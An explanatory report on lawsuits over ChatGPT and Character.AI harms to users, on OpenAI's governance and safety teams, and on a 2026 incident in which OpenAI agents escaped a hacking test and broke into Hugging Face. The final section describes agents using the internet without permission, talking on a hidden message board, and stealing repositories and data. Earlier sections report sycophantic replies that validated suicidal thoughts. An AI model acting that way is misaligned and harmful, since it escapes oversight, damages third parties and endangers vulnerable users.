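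Longer studies have produced less clear evidence of harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, studied 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a text or voice version and a type of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence at the end. But participants decided for themselves how much to use it, so heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

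This matters for the lawsuits because both can be true of the same person. Someone already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is always available, and sycophantic answers may then make the distress worse. Testing this directly would mean exposing vulnerable people to a product researchers suspect of harming them, which no ethics board should approve, so courts will probably have to rely on chat records, company data and expert opinion.

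OpenAI's own estimates suggest how many people such a fault could affect. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, but an answer that is safe for 99.8% of users can still be dangerous to more than a million.

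### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the case the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged him to hide his distress from his family, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information that helped him act on them.

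OpenAI released the sycophantic update two weeks after his death, so it cannot have contributed. The family's complaint concerns GPT-4o as a whole, including its memory, humanlike manner and tendency to agree. OpenAI had already updated the model several times by then.

In October 2025 the family filed a *First Amended Complaint* that accuses OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules on self-harm to keep people talking. The rules are the company's written instructions for how ChatGPT should behave, which it has called the Model Spec since May 2024.

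| Date | Rules on self-harm that the family cites |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content and comes under a section on taking extra care in risky situations |

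The 2022 rule covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. This is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the family's lawyers take it to be, and does not obviously include a user's statement that life feels meaningless. Ostrovsky (2025) notes in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that later versions still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, responds that it is contradictory to tell a chatbot both to continue a conversation and not to make it dangerous.

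The 2024 change has an innocent explanation, which is that a curt refusal can leave a frightened person feeling rejected. Listening is a normal part of helping someone in crisis, but listening for hours every night is not normal, especially if the listener never calls anyone. The complaint cites clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying it is not human and directing the user to someone who can help. This approach differs from both the flat refusal of 2022 and the open-ended conversation of 2024.

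The family also points to the timing of the February 2025 change. Their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. This fits their theory, but a teenager whose condition was worsening might have written more whatever the rules were. A comparison of many users before and after the change would be better evidence, and OpenAI has the records to make one. The lawyers also allege "on information and belief" that the company's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, which means they think this is true but don't yet have the documents to prove it.

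The complaint is stronger on long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line at first but much later give an answer that breaks its rules. The complaint also cites test results from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but only 73.5% in tests that used whole conversations. The conversation tests were also harder in other ways, so length may not explain the entire drop. Even so, a perfect score on single questions was poor evidence that GPT-4o was safe in the way Adam Raine was using it.

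The family claims that OpenAI wanted users' emotional reliance because it would bring market dominance, and notes that the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. They are also suing up to ten unnamed investors, alleging that they pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o early while knowing that this would cut short the safety tests. The complaint doesn't identify any of these investors or quote messages from them, though its claim about competition includes a date and names a rival, Google. A suit filed in December 2025, over a man who killed his mother and himself, names a major OpenAI investor, Microsoft, as a defendant. It alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short. Even if the allegation is true, Microsoft may have had reasons other than its investment, since it also sells products built on OpenAI's models.

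OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 court filing, reported by Carrier Management (2025), the company said that Adam Raine had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described reaching out to others who ignored him. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and objected to its argument that the boy had broken ChatGPT's terms of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted its son's chats selectively and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

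Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate. Even if ChatGPT referred the boy to help a hundred times, it could have sent many harmful replies among thousands of messages, and the lawsuit depends on what it wrote the rest of the time. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that the chatbot caused his death, but safeguards are meant to protect users like him.

The total number of suicides among users also can't show whether ChatGPT saves lives or causes deaths. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week who had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT died by suicide. He assumed that about a tenth of the world's roughly 15,000 weekly suicides involved a ChatGPT user. This calculation would give the same figure whatever effect the chatbot had.

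The case has not reached trial, and the litigation could last for years. In February 2026, a California judge approved a request to coordinate it with 11 others in San Francisco and paused them all until a trial judge was in place (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July, there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

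### Other suits against OpenAI

Seven more suits followed the Raine case in California in November 2025, and the OECD recorded them in its database of AI incidents under the title *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the first eight cases concerned suicides, by people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight involved minors, so keeping children off ChatGPT would not have prevented most of the alleged harm.

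The suits have since spread to other kinds of injury:

| Kind of harm | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|
| Suicide | ChatGPT validated suicidal thoughts or failed to interrupt them |
| Delusions | Months of conversation led users into psychosis |
| Violence against others | ChatGPT contributed to a man's killing of his mother, and to a shooting at Florida State University |
| Medical advice | ChatGPT gave dangerous instructions about medicines, or led a user to delay treatment |
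| Deception and privacy | OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety and collected children's data without proper consent |

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced one new death case and two psychosis cases in October. The 15-year-old who died had no history of mental health problems, according to the complaint. If that is right, OpenAI could not use its main defence from the Raine case. The two people in the psychosis cases are recovering. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

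The violence cases also involve an externality, because the dead include people who never used ChatGPT. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about the man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a woman's claim. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

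The pursuit of engagement explains less in the medical cases. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor says that its advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If the allegations are true, sycophancy may have played a part, since a sycophantic chatbot tends to support a patient's existing plan. But ordinary factual errors would be enough to explain what happened.

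States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed the first suit, against both the company and Altman, in June 2026. Eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge in the October suits as deception. The states say that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also say that sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida's suit raises similar concerns.

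A deception claim avoids some of the difficulty in the families' cases. A family has to connect one person's death to ChatGPT, whereas a state can focus on whether what OpenAI told the public was true. The state suits are also a closer test of accountability to customers, because they depend on whether the company disclosed the faults it knew about. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment on the mental health cases, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Since September 2025 it has introduced parental controls and alerts to parents, and in February 2026 it said that adult users would soon be able to name a contact for it to notify if the user seemed to need help.

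### Character.AI's growth and its deal with Google

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities, friends or romantic partners. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, where managers had declined to release a chatbot the two had helped build. Shazeer later said that large companies faced "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun. His remark supports the view that an established reputation makes a company careful, and it suggests that he already wanted to move quickly before any venture capitalist was involved.

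Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. In March 2023 the company raised $150 million from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, at a valuation of $1 billion. It had little revenue, and its case to investors depended heavily on how many people used the app and for how long. The company said active users spent about two hours a day on the site. It later reported about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of them under 18. In a late 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center found that 9% of American teenagers had used the app.

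In August 2024, Google rehired both founders, hired some of their researchers, and licensed Character.AI's technology for reportedly about $2.7 billion. Google did not buy the company, but much of the money went to its shareholders. The venture investors received about two and a half times what they had paid 17 months earlier, Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars, and the remaining employees kept the company.

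In February 2024, a 14-year-old Florida boy who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, about two months after the deal. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to seem human and marketed them to children without adequate safeguards. The company said it took users' safety seriously and had added new protections. Google said it had played no part in developing the app.

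Broughman and Wansley argue that the consequences of a risk can come after investors have sold, and the dates here fit that pattern. The venture funds had their money before the first family filed a claim, though limited liability would have protected them in any case. No public evidence shows that the funds knew of the death or hurried the deal because of it. Google also had a simpler motive, since it wanted Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind most modern language models. The funds' return of two and a half times their investment was also small for venture capital.

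Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that its chatbot's output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she also treated the app as a product for the design claims, which exposes its maker to stricter rules than a service faces. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service".

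Other families sued Character.AI in Texas, Colorado and New York. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle those cases and Garcia's on undisclosed terms. The settlements presumably compensated the families, but they also ruled out a trial that might have revealed what the company knew about its young users.

By then Character.AI had restricted minors' access. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and reports for parents in early 2025. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25, starting with a limit of two hours a day. It offered them tools for making videos and stories instead.

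The ban removed the feature that young users came for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company would do anything for engagement. When it announced the ban, the company was facing several lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and two senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban AI companions for minors. The departure of its venture investors 14 months earlier may also have contributed to the decision. Minors were a small share of its users, so the ban cost the company less than it would have cost a business that depended on teenagers, and it may have saved the company a good deal in future claims.

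### Investors, competition or ordinary product metrics

Product metrics are the best-supported explanation, at least for GPT-4o's sycophantic update. OpenAI says it launched the update because test users liked it, despite some of its experts' doubts. It doesn't mention investors or a rival's release in its account. Any company that improves its product by testing versions on users could make the same mistake, even one that was owned by its employees or had never raised money. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 similarly won votes on a public leaderboard with long answers and emoticons.

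Somebody at OpenAI, however, decided how much a returning user should count, and the evidence points more towards competition as the reason for that decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a set of goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

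OpenAI says that it does not try to hold people's attention, and that it cares whether they get done what they came to do. Subscription pricing gives this some support. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they send 100 messages or 10,000, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses. Long conversations with a lonely user therefore reduce the profit on that subscription. But heavy users may be less likely to cancel, and free users who come back often may eventually pay. OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it a more direct reason to keep people using it.

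Investors may also influence the pursuit of engagement indirectly. A company that has to raise billions of dollars must show growth, and OpenAI announces its number of weekly users more often than any other figure. If investors pay for growth, managers do not need to be told to set a target for daily users. This is plausible, and in Broughman and Wansley's model preferred stock can similarly change a founder's choices without anyone giving an order. But it is hard to test, because a profitable company with the same competitors might set the same target. The case for investor influence is stronger at Character.AI, which in 2023 had little to offer its backers except a large and absorbed audience, though its founders had wanted to release such a product before they had any backers.

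Internal messages could distinguish between these explanations. The plaintiffs in San Francisco are entitled to ask for any documents showing that OpenAI's executives discussed a funding round when they set GPT-4o's launch date or decided how much users' ratings should count.

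## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its investors

OpenAI's founders had tried to keep investors from influencing decisions like these. They set the company up as a charity, and when it later needed investors' money, they left the charity's board in charge. In November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within five days.

### A charity with investors

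Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its goal was to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It relied on donations, including $38 million from Musk, who left the board in 2018. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors.

The directors soon decided that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could sell shares, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a study by Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026).

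The subsidiary capped investors' returns at up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. If an investor with the highest cap put in $10 million and its share of the profits eventually came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. If the share came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

Very few investments return 100 times the amount invested. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion would be $1.3 trillion. With a 49% share, Microsoft would reach that limit only if OpenAI were worth about $2.7 trillion, more than twice its reported valuation in November 2026. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, but it did little to reduce the incentive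 to pursue that success.

The board's control was a stronger protection. The nonprofit's directors ran the subsidiary, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and making sure it benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The directors could dismiss the chief executive or turn down a profitable product without asking investors, who had no power to replace them. OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their entire investment and would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation".

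Few people could legally hold OpenAI's directors to the nonprofit's mission. According to *Amoral Drift*, typically only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the board's duties, so a customer with a complaint about ChatGPT could not.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Two of them, Altman and Brockman, ran the company, and a third, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call. Brockman, whom they had left out of the call, resigned in protest.

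The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him. It did not accuse him of releasing an unsafe product. According to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite, some directors thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly and too secretively, and the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Toner later said the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

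Microsoft heard about Altman's dismissal only minutes before it happened. It publicly said that it remained committed to OpenAI while privately pressing the board to bring him back. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed the board to reinstate him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible statement of the directors' legal duty, but it was unlikely to reassure employees.

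On November 19 the board named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Microsoft also assured OpenAI's other employees that it had jobs for them. The next day about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, was among them. On November 22 the board gave in. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. (It later gave this up because of antitrust concerns.)

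The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors. *Amoral Drift* reports that during the crisis, investors were pulling out of such deals and considering whether to value the shares at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and in February 2024 Thrive Capital bought the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

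This does not prove that employees signed the letter for the money. They may have admired Altman, resented a dismissal that the board barely explained, or signed because nearly everyone around them had. Comparing the signing rates of employees with more and fewer shares would do little to separate these motives, because 91% of the staff signed.

Microsoft had a different kind of power, which did not require a vote on the board. Much of its investment was thought to consist of credits for its computing services, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff new jobs and the computers they needed to do them.

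Several OpenAI investors openly wanted a decision reversed, and the board reversed it, whereas no public document connects a particular decision at Cruise to pressure from investors. But the OpenAI decision was about who ran the company, not product safety, and there is no documented harm to customers. The threat of a mass resignation probably mattered more than the investors' calls for a reversal, since without its staff, there would have been little left of OpenAI to invest in.

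### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns, and the nonprofit would be just one of its large shareholders. Fried and Reiter link the plan partly to SoftBank, which had reportedly made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-return structure. This is unusually direct evidence of an investor influencing a company's governance, although the reported condition concerned the cap rather than any safety rule.

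The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had to review the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says their intervention led OpenAI to decide in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. That October, both states agreed not to object to the revised plan, which removed the cap and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

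| Owner of OpenAI's business, October 2025 | Share | Power over its directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the valuation reaches a target | Appoints all of them and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | 27% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some |
| Other investors, and current and former employees | 47% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some |

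Shareholders other than the foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but only if two thirds of their votes are in favour. If every share has one vote, Microsoft held about 36% of those votes in October 2025, enough to block any removal. The rest held about 64%, just short of two thirds. Even if they all agreed, the foundation could immediately fill the empty seats with people of its own choice. (OpenAI has raised more money since, so the percentages will have changed.)

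OpenAI's main safety commitment is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk tests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is barred from sitting on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

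OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds some supervision. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission, gives up its sole right to appoint directors, or lets the headquarters leave California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

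Users get little from the agreement directly. One clause commits OpenAI to keep taking measures to reduce risks "to teens and others", but it specifies neither the measures nor a standard for judging them. The agreement includes no promise to tell customers about faults or to compensate them.

Outside safety and security, OpenAI's directors follow the ordinary Delaware rule for public benefit corporations, which lets them strike almost any balance between profit and other interests. A decision stands if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something a person of sound judgment could approve. Until OpenAI lists its shares, only shareholders with at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance, and a 2% stake is worth $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

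Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had achieved. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, which on balance supports Weissman's point. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

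Another weakness was that every foundation director except Kolter initially also sat on the company's board. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board, and two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

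The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, because its 26% stake gains $26 billion whenever the company's value rises by $100 billion. It can spend that money on good causes, and it has pledged $25 billion for work on health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). A director who wants to cure diseases might therefore hesitate to delay a profitable product.

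The committee gained its powers in September 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A committee that mainly watches for catastrophic risks may not examine an update to a chatbot's personality.

### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He alleged that they had breached the charitable trust under which he donated his money, and had unjustly enriched themselves through the for-profit business. OpenAI's founders answered that he had known about their plans all along. Musk also owned a rival AI company.

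On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously decided in less than two hours that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. It found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his claims outside a three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, Michigan Public reported.

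The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), it also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so, or whether Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence. Musk said publicly that he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the plans is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

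The dismissal removed an obstacle to OpenAI's IPO, but it does not mean a court has approved the new structure. The two attorneys general remain the main outsiders who can hold OpenAI to its mission.

### The closing of the safety teams

A board's control also depends on staff who can tell it about problems. Since 2024, OpenAI has closed or broken up several teams that worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

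| Team | Its work | Closed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI systems more capable than people | May 2024 | OpenAI said it would integrate the work into its wider research |
| AGI readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | October 2024 | Members moved to other teams |
| Mission alignment | Keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values | February 2026 | Members moved to other roles, and the leader became "chief futurist" |
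| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Separate leaders for each risk report to the head of safety |

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned in 2024 and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". Other employees had a financial reason to stay quiet. Since at least 2019, departing employees stood to lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The practice became public in May 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned the mission alignment team (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

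The most disputed case is the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team, and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Both accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in different groups each handle one kind of risk.

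OpenAI called the change streamlining. The company made it while preparing for its IPO, when Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The timing fits a wish to look lean to investors, but no public document shows that investors asked for the change.

There is also a reasonable case for splitting up such a team. Product engineers can ignore a central safety group's warnings, whereas a specialist who works beside them can catch a problem earlier. And OpenAI did slow the development of a model in August 2026, because the model's hacking abilities had reached a "critical" threshold in the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing models and for the safeguards they need. OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

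OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist all left in the summer of 2026. One person told Axios that the wider departures that summer were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Business executives left too, so OpenAI was not removing only safety staff. Yearly figures for the staff and computing power it gives to safety would be better evidence than the names of its teams.

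The changes still matter to the foundation's committee because it can only stop dangers it knows about. A single preparedness team could give the committee one overall assessment. Now an employee of the company that wants to release the model is responsible for combining several assessments.

### Too weak or too powerful

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies abandon their social goals. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 each because it avoids pollution, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $12. A shareholder with one share in a million knows that refusing will not stop the takeover, and may accept the extra $2 even if they hate pollution. The company's directors can anticipate this and may decide to pollute before a bidder replaces them.

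OpenAI had no scattered shareholders of this kind, so the chapter proposes another cause. It calls employees and suppliers who own shares "superstakeholders", because they want higher profits and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI had protected its board against shareholder votes and lawsuits, but not against its engineers leaving or Microsoft hiring them. The chapter describes this account of 2023 as speculation.

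The chapter considers paying employees in shares, with the number depending on safety. An engineer might receive 1,000 shares after three years if there has been no serious accident, and fewer if there has. But someone has to define and measure safety, and a danger might appear only after ten years. A company could instead pay its staff in cash and raise the money by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would lend the sums that AI requires on those terms. The chapter concludes that society should not leave serious risks to companies' own arrangements.

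Fried and Reiter agree that such boards may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They compare them with the board of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their differences in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

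Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning the directors harmed both the investors and their own mission. They think the same happened at OpenAI, where the directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman returned, and researchers known for their concern about safety, including Sutskever, later left to start competitors.

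The comparison is weaker for OpenAI than for the ice cream company. OpenAI's investors had a bad week but no lasting loss, since the company's valuation nearly tripled within three months. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, and the researchers who left might have done so anyway. Two companies are also too few to show how often such boards fail, particularly when one of the two boards worked quietly for two decades. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

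*Amoral Drift* better explains why the board lost. It also fits OpenAI's decision to drop the cap when it needed more money. The paper did not predict that two state governments would make OpenAI keep the nonprofit in control, but their intervention supports its argument that companies' own arrangements are not enough.

Fried and Reiter offer more useful guidance on what a board should be able to do. Dismissing a popular chief executive united employees and investors against the directors because it threatened everyone's job and savings at once. Delaying one model for a month would threaten much less, and the foundation's committee now has clear authority to order such a delay. It is unknown whether the committee would delay a product that investors were waiting for.

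Fried and Reiter doubt that the current directors will repeat the events of 2023, because OpenAI presumably chose them to behave differently and they know that the staff could leave. They also expect few companies to copy a board that investors can never remove. Anthropic, for instance, lets a large majority of its shareholders dismiss the trust that appoints some of its directors. Even a brave board at one company may achieve little, because competitors can take up the profitable projects it refuses.

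## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but a model can do harm while the company is still testing it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Several states opened inquiries, and California sued.

### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym that requires them to find and use weaknesses in software. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that stop customers from using them for attacks. The agents should have had no way to reach the internet. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, and a more capable research prototype, which did most of the hacking.

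OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, give these dates from it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on an improvised message board |
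| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about the message board, and staff on call let the test continue |
| July 8 | The main attack begins |
| July 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alarm |
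| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI also asked two outside groups to investigate: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says the attack lasted six days, while California's lawyers say it lasted roughly two and a half. Six days matches the whole period from July 8 to July 13, and the shorter figure probably refers to the peak.

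Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, shut the agents out and reported the attack to the police. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, but added that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This last claim is accurate only in the sense that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after the attack had ended.

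The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

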